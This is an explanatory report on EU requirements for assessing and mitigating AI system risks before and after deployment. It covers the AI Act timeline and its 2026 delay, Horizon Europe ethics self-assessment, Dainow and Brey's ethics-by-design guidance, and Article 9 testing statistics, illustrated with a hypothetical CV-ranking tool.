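# Risk assessment and mitigation for AI systems before and after deployment

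## What must be in place, when, and who is bound

Risk assessment for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means identifying what harm the system could do and estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. Mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely, less severe or quicker to stop. The European Union (EU) expects both from research projects it funds. From December 2027, the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will also make both a legal duty for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

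The risk assessment and the procedures for dealing with harm discovered later must be in place before deployment. A system is deployed when anyone first uses it on real people or real tasks, including inside the company that built it. The organisation then runs the procedures and updates the assessment for as long as the system is in use.

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) states that EU funding applicants' risk assessment and mitigation measures "must cover the development, deployment and post-deployment phases". Applicants describe the risks and measures in the proposal, usually before the project has built anything, so they can only plan for the time after deployment. Those who cannot yet identify the risks describe how they will detect, assess and address them, or explain why the project needs no such procedure.

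### Having a procedure, carrying it out, updating it

Calling a procedure "in place" may mean that it exists, that somebody is following it, or that it still fits the system. For example, a software company that builds a program for ranking job applications has a procedure if it has named someone to receive complaints and set the error rate at which it will switch the ranking off. It follows the procedure if that person reads the complaints, somebody calculates the error rate every month, and the company switches the ranking off when the rate passes the limit. It needs to update the procedure when it learns that employers have begun using the program to rank their own staff for promotion, because it assessed the program only for outside applicants.

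Having a risk procedure, carrying it out and keeping it up to date are separate tasks, and an organisation can manage one and fail at the others. It can have a plan that nobody reads, or monitor diligently against a list of risks that went out of date two years ago. Before release, a company can finish only the first task, though it can and should rehearse the procedure. A demand for "post-deployment measures" before deployment is therefore consistent, because it requires the plan before release and the work afterwards.

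Post-market monitoring is the AI Act's term for a developer's systematic review of a system in use. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, the purpose of that monitoring is to find any need to "immediately apply any necessary corrective or preventive actions". To act immediately, a company also needs to have designed its response before it finds a fault.

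An organisation cannot rely on testing alone, however thorough, because some faults show only in use. The European Commission warns applicants that how a system is deployed or used may change its ethical characteristics, so it applies its rules even to projects that use AI without building it. In *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, Dainow and Brey (2021) note that the risks of the research phase can differ from those of deployment, and that unfair effects on particular groups may take years to appear, especially if someone diverts the system from its original purpose. Testing the ranking program on last year's applications shows how it would have ordered those applicants, but not that busy recruiters will stop reading after the tenth name.

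Correcting a system quickly is not enough, because some harms cannot be undone. Under the Act, developers will have to report serious incidents to an authority, including a person's death and the "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Smaller harms can also be irreversible. By the time the company repairs its ranking program, the employer has given the job to somebody else, so the repair helps only later applicants.

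EU legislators recently addressed mitigation before and after release in a single prohibition. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems built to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, unless the developer has reasonable safeguards "to reliably prevent, and where necessary correct" that outcome. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, gives examples of safeguards for both stages. Before release, developers can clean the training data and train the model to refuse such requests. After release, they can detect abuse and act on reports, and they must take reasonable corrective measures if they learn that users have got round the safeguards.

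### The terms, and the Act's names for them

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It gives no formula for combining the two, so assessors have to judge how a rare but fatal fault compares with a common but trivial one. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and a named person has to accept or refuse it. If the ranking program still misjudges applicants with employment gaps after the company has tried every repair it can think of, that person has to decide whether to sell it anyway. Without such a decision, the company accepts the risk by default and no one is accountable for it.

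A developer is whoever builds an AI system or supplies it under their own name. The Act's term is "provider", which includes a company that has a contractor build the system and then markets it under its own brand, whether for payment or free. An operator is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as the employer in the example. The Act's term is "deployer", which excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

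The Act uses "operator" more broadly than this report does, to cover six roles: provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. One organisation may hold more than one of them. In this report's terms, an employer that builds a ranking program for its own use is both developer and operator, since the Act treats supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. Roles can also change over a system's life, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces how one turns into another.

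The Act has no exact equivalent of "deployment". It refers instead to "placing on the market" (the first supply of a system in the EU) and "putting into service" (supply for first use). A temporary trial in real-world conditions counts as neither, provided the developer meets the Act's conditions for such trials. But the job applicants in the trial are real, and a bad ranking can keep them from getting a job. The trial is therefore already deployment in the ordinary sense, and the assessment should come before it.

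### Three documents with different legal force

The ethics-by-design note by Dainow and Brey is optional. A panel of experts drafted it at the Commission's request to explain how developers can treat ethical principles as system requirements from the first stage of development. Its opening pages state that it is not official EU guidance, that the approach is "not mandatory" for applicants to Horizon Europe (the EU's main research programme), and that it creates no new obligations for researchers. Many of the requirements later in the note contain the word MUST in capitals, but this expresses what Dainow and Brey think an ethical system needs. Applicants may follow the note to help demonstrate compliance, but no one can penalise them for choosing another method.

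The self-assessment carries more weight. The Commission calls its instructions "no more than a 'how to' guide", but applicants must complete the assessment if their proposal raises any issue on the ethics checklist, which includes developing, deploying or using AI. The Commission wrote the instructions mainly for Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe programme and the European Defence Fund. If the project wins funding, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and can create binding obligations, which the funder can later enforce through checks, reviews or audits. A project that promised quarterly bias tests in its self-assessment may therefore be obliged to run them.

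The requirement is somewhat flexible. Although the sentence about the three phases is unqualified, the European Commission's checklist asks for a detailed risk assessment and mitigation plan "if relevant", and reserves a full algorithmic or human rights impact assessment for serious or complex cases. A team that uses an off-the-shelf tool to transcribe its own meetings can presumably explain in a paragraph why it needs no detailed plan, but a team that builds software for ranking job applicants cannot.

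The AI Act is law and applies regardless of EU funding. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) describes it as applying globally to developers, operators, importers and distributors that place AI on the EU market. Its requirements depend on how the AI is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk, from nine prohibited practices to systems with minimal or no risk. The duties of assessment, monitoring and correction apply mainly to high-risk systems, the level just below the prohibited practices.

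Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, and the Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, credit scoring that decides who gets a loan, and exam scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as the AI component of a surgical robot. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

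### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service last updated in October 2026, lists the other main stages.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
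| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The amendment postponed the deadline for the listed uses by sixteen months from 2 August 2026, and the deadline for the regulated products by twelve months from 2 August 2027.

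The postponement covers only three sections of the Act, which contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the main duties of developers and operators. The articles on post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting are in a different chapter, and their start date did not change. However, they apply to high-risk systems, and the test for classifying a system as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. On a plain reading, these articles therefore cover no systems before then.

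Systems that reach the market before the new dates are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless the developer significantly changes their design afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of its ranking program in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged program to new customers in 2029. The prohibitions still apply to such systems, and developers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

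This large gap gives private companies a reason to release systems early and change them little. A research project that wins an EU grant today to build a ranking program must already plan for the time after deployment under its grant agreement, while a company selling a similar program has no such duty under the AI Act for another year. The company may never have one if it doesn't change the design.

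The European Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, in which national ministers sit, completed the adoption on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The amendment was signed on 8 July, according to the entry in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Two sources give other adoption dates. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian regulator, gives 8 July, the date of signature. The European Parliament timeline gives 29 May, which looks like a mistake because none of these steps took place that day.

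### The dispute over the delay

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 because companies and authorities did not yet have what they needed to apply the rules. According to a working paper of the Council of the EU, it first proposed that the high-risk rules begin once it confirmed that support tools "that offer legal certainty" were available, or on set final dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred what the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls a fixed timeline. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will now begin on that date even if the tools are late again.

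Neither the harmonised standards nor the enforcement system was in place. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that give a developer who follows them a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Hanane Taidi, who heads the association of companies that carry out independent compliance checks, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and that without those authorities no one can officially approve the companies that are to do the checking. The European Parliament (2026) reports in a briefing that the Commission's own consultations found the same bottlenecks. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council add that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs.

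These reasons are not equally strong. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, points out that the standards are voluntary and that developers can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally have applied without them. The law does require national enforcement structures, so Caroli considers the member states' delay in setting them up the more substantial cause. That seems legally right, but it does not answer the argument about cost, since a small company without a standard to follow has to work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector and then prove that it complies.

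Business critics wanted a delay but doubted it would be enough. In February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged legislators to pass the postponement quickly as a separate law and then examine, without the pressure of a deadline, whether the Act works in practice. The industry association warned that combining the two steps would "lock in avoidable design flaws for years", but Parliament and the Council kept them together.

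After the law passed, Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only gained time, because the Act's faults lie in its design. The same standards are supposed to serve healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that works for one field may be close to meaningless for another. Few inspection bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. The amendment lets one body do the whole assessment, but this helps only if enough such bodies exist. A developer who could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new date arrives.

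Events since then partly support Raposo's prediction but don't settle it. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that supply AI systems, appeared in October 2026. According to the European Parliament's research service, all the others were still in development, with little more than a year to go. The complaint about design is harder to test, because nobody has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. It also concerns how a developer proves compliance more than whether the developer needs an assessment and a plan, both of which a company can write without waiting for a standard.

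## What the EU's ethics-by-design guidance asks at each stage

The note by Dainow and Brey, dated 25 November 2021, gives developers instructions they can use to write a risk assessment before the standards arrive. It divides the building of an AI system into six phases and assigns risk work to each. It also covers buying, deploying and monitoring a system. Much of it comes from an older list of questions and two research projects.

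### From a list of questions to a list of tasks

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. On 8 April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which contained seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. One chapter was a draft list of questions that organisations could ask about their own systems. After a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies, the group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020.

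Several ALTAI questions cover the period after release. The group asks whether the organisation has a "stop button" or another safe way to abort an operation, whether it measures risk continuously, and whether it has tested fallback plans and procedures to trigger them. It also asks whether the organisation can tell when a change to the system requires a new safety review. For the program that ranks job applicants, a fallback plan might have recruiters go back to reading applications in order of arrival.

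Most of the questions are yes-or-no questions, so a team with a one-sentence fallback plan can truthfully answer that it has a plan. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

Two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, turned the principles into tasks. SHERPA studied the ethics of "smart information systems", while SIENNA covered human genomics, human enhancement and AI. *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics* (Resseguier, Brey and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people SIENNA consulted saw no need for more high-level principles and wanted practical instructions. SIENNA therefore drafted an ethics-by-design method based on SHERPA's findings and the expert group's guidelines. Brey and Dainow were among the main contributors, and their note for the Commission is a revision of that draft.

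SHERPA also called for training. Its *Ethics by Design* recommended that the Commission promote the approach among Horizon Europe researchers, and *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) suggested ways to teach it.

### Six principles and five layers

Dainow and Brey use six principles: respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. Technical robustness and safety, one of the expert group's seven requirements, no longer has its own heading, so a team using only their note could overlook ALTAI's questions about attacks on the model, duplicate systems and fallback plans. The Commission's self-assessment guide still tells applicants to demonstrate technical robustness and safety.

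The method turns principles into daily work through five layers, each more specific than the one above it. The principles come first, followed by ethical requirements, which are conditions the system has to meet, and guidelines, which are mostly tasks for particular points in development. The fourth layer is the developer's usual working method, such as Agile, and the fifth is individual tools.

For the ranking program, the fairness principle might become a requirement not to mark applicants down for time away from work through illness or childcare. The matching guideline is to check the training data for that pattern. The company assigns the check to a particular person as part of its normal development schedule and records the result in a datasheet, a standard document about where a dataset came from and what it contains.

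### Risk work in the six phases

The six phases are specifying objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, data collection and preparation, detailed development, and testing. Teams may repeat them or run them in a different order. In *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, Moraes (2026) counts 63 tasks.

**Objectives.** The team checks the system's purpose against the six principles. If the two are fundamentally incompatible, Dainow and Brey write that the project should not proceed. If a violation is unlikely or less serious, the team may continue, but it needs concrete steps to detect and limit the harm early. The team also considers deliberate and accidental misuse. If the potential for misuse is significant, it carries out a risk assessment covering the risks, the design features that would reduce them, and the procedures needed once the system is running. Planning for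 the time after release therefore starts before the system is designed. For example, an employer might use the ranking program to choose whom to dismiss. The company can forbid this in its contracts, but it also needs a way to detect it.

**Requirements.** Once the design plan is complete, Dainow and Brey recommend a full ethical risk and impact assessment. It covers development, deployment and use, including unintended uses, and the team updates it regularly as it learns more. The project should set aside money for the assessment and, if possible, have an ethicist do it. The size of the assessment depends on the severity of the risks and the project's budget.

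The team also writes a plan that names who will carry out each ethics task and who will check it. Somebody needs the authority to enforce ethical decisions. In a small company this may be a part-time role for a senior developer, and in a large one it may be a department represented on the board. Some requirements matter more for some systems than for others. For example, a program that approves loans must be able to explain each decision, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency because it has less effect on people's lives.

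**High-level design.** Dainow and Brey want systems to keep records that people can examine later, for instance when a rejected applicant complains. Logging belongs in the basic design because if the company adds it to its ranking program only after the first complaint, it cannot reconstruct the ranking that caused the complaint. They also want designers to prepare for outside audits and create a way for staff and third parties to report faults, both during development and after deployment.

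**Data.** The team should assume that its data is biased, skewed or incomplete until it has shown otherwise. Past hiring decisions, for example, reflect the preferences of the managers who made them. Where possible, the team should also be able to return to any earlier state of the system and work out what it would have done then. An investigator in September could then test how a hiring program treated an applicant in March, even if the company has since changed the program.

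**Detailed development.** The team now checks the algorithm as well as the data for bias. One method is to change a single fact about an applicant, such as sex, and see whether the ranking changes. Developers build the audit controls and a check for gradual decline in data quality. If staff or outsiders raise a concern that calls for action, the team should act on it before continuing development or deployment.

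**Testing.** The guidance asks developers to treat an ethical failure as seriously as any other bug and to keep working until the system meets its ethical requirements. Dainow and Brey do not regard a system as successfully completed until it does, even if it works well otherwise. Standard tests are unlikely to cover every ethical requirement, so the team needs to design its own. It also needs to test whether users understand the system's limits. For example, a recruiter might read a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant will do the job well, when the score only ranks applicants.

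Resseguier and colleagues say that a system can also go ahead after testing with special guidance or restrictions on its use. Dainow and Brey leave this option out of the final note, which is a loss because a team that cannot fully remove a weakness needs an honest way to record it and limit the damage. For example, the company might release its program for graduate jobs but not for jobs that attract people returning from long career breaks.

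### Planning, buying, deploying and monitoring

The last part of the note is for research projects that use an AI system, whether they built it or bought it. During planning, the project budgets for ethics work and assigns it to named roles. Dainow and Brey warn against assuming that whoever managed ethics during development should also manage it during use, because the developer who knows the code best may have no influence over the recruiters who use the system.

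Dainow and Brey hold that an organisation is responsible for the ethical state of any system it uses, including one that somebody else built. They advise buyers to ask how the developer oversees ethics, to request samples of its documentation and, where appropriate, to make their own risk assessment. This assessment can build on the developer's first one, but it must account for problems that emerged as the system evolved. The AI Act's duties for operators are separate from this advice.

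At deployment, the guidance asks the organisation to update its security and risk policies, train its staff, and delete personal data from the system unless it can justify keeping it. Resseguier and colleagues explain that earlier test results may no longer hold at this stage because the organisation may run the system on data unlike the data its developer used for training.

Dainow and Brey then call for continuing ethical monitoring of all AI systems. The most common reasons, according to Resseguier and colleagues, are that a system may affect users in ways nobody tested, that it may change as it learns, and that the data it receives may deteriorate. The organisation sets goals and metrics, checks them periodically, and proposes improvements if results fall below target.

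It also opens a channel for complaints. Ethical problems often arise for people nobody expected the system to affect, so people who don't use the system must also be able to complain. For example, someone who applies for a job through an agency may not know that the ranking program exists, so a complaint form inside the program wouldn't help them.

### The accountability clause

Dainow and Brey's most direct call to plan for the period after release comes under the principle of accountability. They write that a research proposal should evaluate the system's possible ethics risks, and that this evaluation should include "the risk assessment procedures and the mitigation measures after deployment".

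This wording is ambiguous. If "after deployment" applies only to the mitigation measures, a team could assess the risks once, before release, and then address only the risks it had listed. If it also applies to the risk assessment procedures, the team has to keep looking for new risks while people use the system. The SIENNA draft by Resseguier and colleagues supports the broader reading, since it calls for "a procedure in place for risk assessment and mitigation after deployment". A proposal should therefore explain how the team will find new risks as well as how it will respond to known ones.

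The final wording is weaker than the draft's. In the draft, Resseguier and colleagues write that there "needs to be" such a procedure. In the final version, Dainow and Brey say only that a proposal "should" include one, as appropriate and to a degree that matches the type of research. A team with a nearly finished product has to write much more than a team studying learning algorithms in the abstract, which can write very little.

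The draft was also clearer about who does the work. The operator was largely responsible for the procedure, and the system was expected to include the features the operator would need. Dainow and Brey's clause doesn't assign the work to anyone, so a university could promise monitoring that only an employer can carry out, because only the employer knows which applicants it interviewed and hired.

A stricter requirement under the same principle is that projects MUST document how they will detect undesirable effects, stop them and prevent them from happening again. An adequate entry for the ranking program might state that the employer's head of recruitment will compare the rankings of applicants with and without career gaps every month and can switch the ranking off, and that the developer has to retest the program before anyone switches it back on. A promise to "monitor ethical issues throughout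 the project" would be inadequate because it doesn't specify who will do the monitoring, what they will measure or how they will respond.

### What goes in the proposal and what stays on file

The European Commission divides its self-assessment checklist into information for the proposal and documents that applicants provide or keep on file. The table omits the questions about weapons, which apply only to the European Defence Fund.

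| If the project or its AI system... | In the proposal | Provided or kept on file |
|---|---|---|
| involves AI at all | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI, what it can do and how it reaches decisions; measures against bias; protection of fundamental rights; ethics risks and mitigation | Detailed risk assessment and mitigation plan, if relevant; ethics approvals, if relevant |
| could stigmatise people or discriminate against them | Detailed measures against this | No further document |
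| interacts with, replaces or influences human decisions | How humans will keep meaningful control, and how affected people will know the AI's role | Information sheets and consent forms, if relevant |
| could harm society or the environment | Why the project needs the technology; the risks, and mitigation from research to post-deployment | Algorithmic or human rights impact assessment, in serious or complex cases |
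| raises another ethical issue, such as deception or addiction | The issue and the measures against it | Detailed risk assessment and mitigation plan |

Only the first row applies to all programmes, and the row on social and environmental harm applies to Horizon Europe alone. A Horizon Europe team building the ranking program would have to complete at least the first four rows.

A proposal has to explain the risks and measures, but the detailed assessment behind it may stay in the team's files until somebody asks for it. According to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), a set of slides on Horizon Europe, all applicants assess themselves, reviewers then screen the proposals on the main and reserve lists, and ethics checks and reviews can follow while the project runs. If a team wrote a good summary without doing a proper assessment, this may not be discovered until that last stage.

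The Commission suggests ALTAI as a basis for applicants who cannot yet identify the risks and have to describe a procedure instead. The ranking program's team could promise to complete ALTAI after choosing a model and again before the first trial with real applicants, and to send both results to an ethics adviser. The Commission highly recommends an adviser for projects with significant ethics risks. Advisers must be independent of the project and report regularly to both the team and the funder.

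If an unexpected ethical issue arises during the project, the team must immediately contact the funder through its online account and describe the issue and how the team intends to respond.

### Which versions are current

The slides, dated 4 March 2026, still refer to version 2.0 of the Commission's self-assessment guide, from 13 July 2021. The Commission's copy of Dainow and Brey's note is version 1.0, and its privacy section still contains drafting comments, including a question about whether to add requirements on data trusts. Moraes writes that Brey and Dainow updated the approach in 2023, but that update did not replace the Commission's document.

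Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (version 3.1, 2026) is more recent than the Commission's guide and has almost the same title. Eureka, an international network that supports research and innovation projects, added information about the AI Act in 2023 and 2025, whereas the Commission's guide still describes the Act as a proposal awaiting adoption.

The Commission strongly encourages applicants to use the ALTAI list "before" the Act's adoption and entry into force, so, read literally, that encouragement no longer applies. But the list remains a reasonable choice because the Commission also refers applicants to it for detailed requirements, with no time limit.

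Applicants should read the rules of their particular call as well as the guide, because some requirements have changed. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the ethics section of its Horizon Europe model grant agreement for calls that allow dual use. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog (2025) reports that applicants for the EU's postdoctoral fellowships no longer have to address the technical robustness of AI under the first award criterion, though they still complete the ethics self-assessment.

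The term has also become broader. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) defines ethics by design as covering the monitoring of a system and its regulatory requirements as well as its design and development. Dainow and Brey discuss monitoring separately in their note, under "ethical deployment and use".

### What the guidance leaves open

Dainow and Brey tell organisations to monitor periodically and to have targets, but don't say how often to monitor or how strict the targets should be. When a system misses its target, the organisation should "propose improvements". The note sets no deadline for acting and no level of failure at which the organisation must suspend the system. The company could discover in January that its program pushes down applicants with career gaps, propose a correction in June, and still have followed the monitoring guidelines, even though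 applicants lost jobs during those five months.

The EU's ethics-by-design guidance sets firmer rules for the period before release. A project with an unacceptable aim should stop, and a system that fails its ethical requirements is considered unfinished. The guidance has no comparable rule for systems already in use, even though the harm then falls on real people.

Leaving out the numbers is reasonable because the note covers everything from chatbots to robots, and no single error rate or deadline would suit them all. However, Dainow and Brey could have told each project to set its own limits before release and to state what happens when the system exceeds them. This would have given staff a rule to follow while keeping the guidance flexible. Teams can still add such limits themselves.

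Funded research projects pose a separate problem because they may end before anyone deploys their systems. Dainow and Brey mention this when discussing function creep, the gradual spread of a system to uses that nobody assessed. But they recommend complaint channels for systems that go into use during the project, and the funder's checks also happen during the project. By the time anyone needs the post-deployment plan, the researchers may have moved to other jobs and spent the money. Neither the note nor the AI section of the Commission's guide names anyone to take over.

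A project can partly solve this by treating the plan as one of its results. It can give the plan to whoever takes over the system, along with the test records and a list of known weaknesses, and make accepting the plan a condition of the licence. This settles who is responsible for the plan, though the new owner may still not follow it.

### Ethics without enforcement

Dainow and Brey describe their method as one possible approach, state that their checklist is not exhaustive, and accept that developers may not find suitable tools for every requirement. Moraes points out that the approach specifies what developers should do but leaves them to decide how.

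The SIENNA draft is more open about the difficulty of adopting the method. Resseguier and colleagues compare it to reorganising a business, with all the political, managerial and financial difficulties this brings. Teams may need new roles and may have to replace some of their tools. They expect full compliance only from organisations that value ethical AI as much as reliability or profit. Elsewhere in the report, they accept that an ethics of abstract principles is poorly equipped to deal with deep social and political problems.

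Moraes, a legal scholar, argues that ethics by design cannot protect people's rights even if developers apply it well. Ethical values do not always match legal rights, and ethical theories conflict with one another. When two values clash, the method provides no procedure for weighing them and no authority to decide between them. For example, to check whether the ranking program disadvantages disabled applicants, the company needs to know who is disabled, but privacy is a reason not to ask. If the company chooses badly, nobody can require it to make a better choice.

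Moraes illustrates this with an imaginary system that helps a public authority decide who receives social benefits. The example draws on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's algorithm treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. The authority wrongly reclaimed money from tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned in January 2021. Moraes argues that with ethics by design, officials might test such a system for bias and train caseworkers, but would still decide for themselves how to balance speed against fairness. A family that lost its benefits could do little more than complain informally or seek political support.

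Moraes prefers "legal protection by design", building a system so that people can exercise their legal rights against it. The logs and human oversight may be much the same, but they now supply evidence for a regulator or court. Under the AI Act, the family could complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of the decision.

The criticism is only partly right for EU-funded projects. A self-assessment can become binding, so a team that uses the note to write its own may turn optional advice into an obligation. But the team owes that obligation to the funder, and a rejected job applicant has no obvious way to rely on it and probably does not know it exists.

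Dainow and Brey also partly answer the complaint that nobody can settle a dispute, since they expect organisations to give named people the authority to enforce ethical decisions. This can end an argument between developers, but it protects outsiders less, because the person who decides usually works for the organisation whose system caused the harm.

Legal protection has weaknesses too. Moraes's own example is the cookie banner, which is supposed to let people control the use of their data, but Moraes acknowledges that many banners use deceptive designs to make people accept more than they need to. The AI Act's main duties also cover only high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. Ethics by design can apply to any system, starting with the first discussion of its purpose, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon.

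The two positions are compatible in practice. Moraes accepts that ethics by design can help developers identify the relevant principles, and Dainow and Brey state that their method does not rule out further measures to comply with the law. Careful design may make an unfair ranking less likely, but Moraes is right that an applicant who receives one still needs an outside authority that can order the company to act.

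## Assessing risk before release and what testing cannot rule out

The AI Act will let outside authorities hold developers of high-risk systems to a process for managing risk. *Article 9*, in the amended text the European Commission has put online, requires developers to document this process and run it throughout a system's life. Much of the work, including testing, comes before release. A system that never fails in testing can still cause harm, but its developer can calculate how much risk could remain.

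The example from here on is a harsher version of the ranking program. The company now sells a CV-screening tool that rejects applicants who lack a required qualification. The tool handles 100,000 applications a day across all customers. Nobody has noticed that, for 1 applicant in 20,000, it misreads a document and rejects them for lacking a qualification they have.

### The steps in Article 9

The developer first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For the screening tool, these include misread documents and unfair treatment of women or disabled applicants. The developer must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to fill apprenticeships.

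The developer then estimates the risks, both for the system's intended use and for misuse it could reasonably foresee. For instance, an employer might use the tool on diplomas in languages the developer never tested. Article 9 is slightly unclear here, because its identification step mentions only intended use, and misuse first appears in the estimation step. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, clarifies that developers should consider both when identifying risks.

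The duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, if an employer advertises its jobs only to friends of its managers, the company that built the screening tool is not responsible for that. After release, the developer must add any risks its monitoring finds to the list.

Article 9 then ranks the measures for dealing with risks. The developer first removes or reduces a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible. It adds controls for what it cannot eliminate, and it gives operators information and, where appropriate, training. If a tool might misread documents, a design measure would be to have it pass anything it cannot read clearly to a person. A control would be to have a recruiter check every rejection, and information would be a warning in the manual that the tool makes mistakes with scans. The warning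 is the weakest measure because it works only if a busy recruiter reads and acts on it. Developers must consider how much knowledge and training they can expect their customers to have.

Safeguards also need to be independent, so that a single cause does not disable several at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1961 accident in which an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single switch prevented the explosion. The screening tool's safeguards could also fail together. If the tool misreads a CV and recruiters check the rejection by reading the tool's own summary, they will see the same error and confirm the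 rejection.

Before release, the developer must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has already set. Setting them first matters because a team that sees three wrongful rejections before choosing a limit can easily persuade itself that three is acceptable. Article 9 gives no figures, so each developer chooses thresholds that suit the system's purpose.

Finally, somebody judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Both judgements are necessary because small risks add up. A company might tolerate five wrongful rejections a day from misread documents, but not a total of fifty a day from ten different faults.

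### A fault that gets through 10,000 tests

Suppose the company collects 10,000 applications, has people work out the correct decision for each, and runs them through the tool. Each application has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exposing the fault. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

The test therefore misses the fault about 61% of the time. After release, the fault affects about five people a day, or more than 1,800 a year if the tool runs every day. The tool takes less than two and a half hours to process as many real applications as there were test cases.

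The company, of course, does not know the true rate. It knows only that it ran 10,000 tests and saw no failures. Statisticians have a shortcut for this situation, the rule of three. Let *p* be the unknown failure rate and *n* the number of tests. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5%:

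(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one failure.

If 10,000 tests produce no wrongful rejections, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10,000, or 30 wrongful rejections a day. The real number may be five or zero, but at this level of confidence the company cannot justify promising its customers fewer than 30.

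| Tests without a failure | Chance that the 1-in-20,000 fault goes unseen | 95% upper bound on wrongful rejections a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 61% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 22% | 10 |
| 60,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 300,000 | less than 1 in a million | 1 |

A developer can work backwards from the last column to set the threshold that Article 9 requires. If the company decides that it will accept at most ten wrongful rejections a day, it needs 30,000 clean tests. This also forces it to write down how many people it is prepared to turn away by mistake, which a target such as "99.9% accuracy" hides. (At 100,000 applications a day, 99.9% accuracy means 100 wrong decisions.)

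Requiring a perfect result can also mean turning down acceptable tools. A tool that wrongly rejects five people a day is within the limit of ten, but it would get through 30,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. To turn down acceptable tools less often, a company needs a larger sample and a rule, set beforehand, that allows a few failures.

### When the test cases are too similar or of the wrong kind

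The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the applications the tool will receive. Real test sets often violate both assumptions.

Suppose the company saved money by writing 500 CVs and producing 20 versions of each with different names and dates. If the fault depends on a document's layout, all 20 versions of a CV pass or fail together. The company then has about 500 independent tests instead of 10,000, and the upper bound rises from 30 wrongful rejections a day to 600. A similar problem arises when a team finds a failure, repairs it and runs the same 10,000 cases again. The second run will show no failures, but the team has fitted the tool to those cases, so the team needs new ones before it can use the formula.

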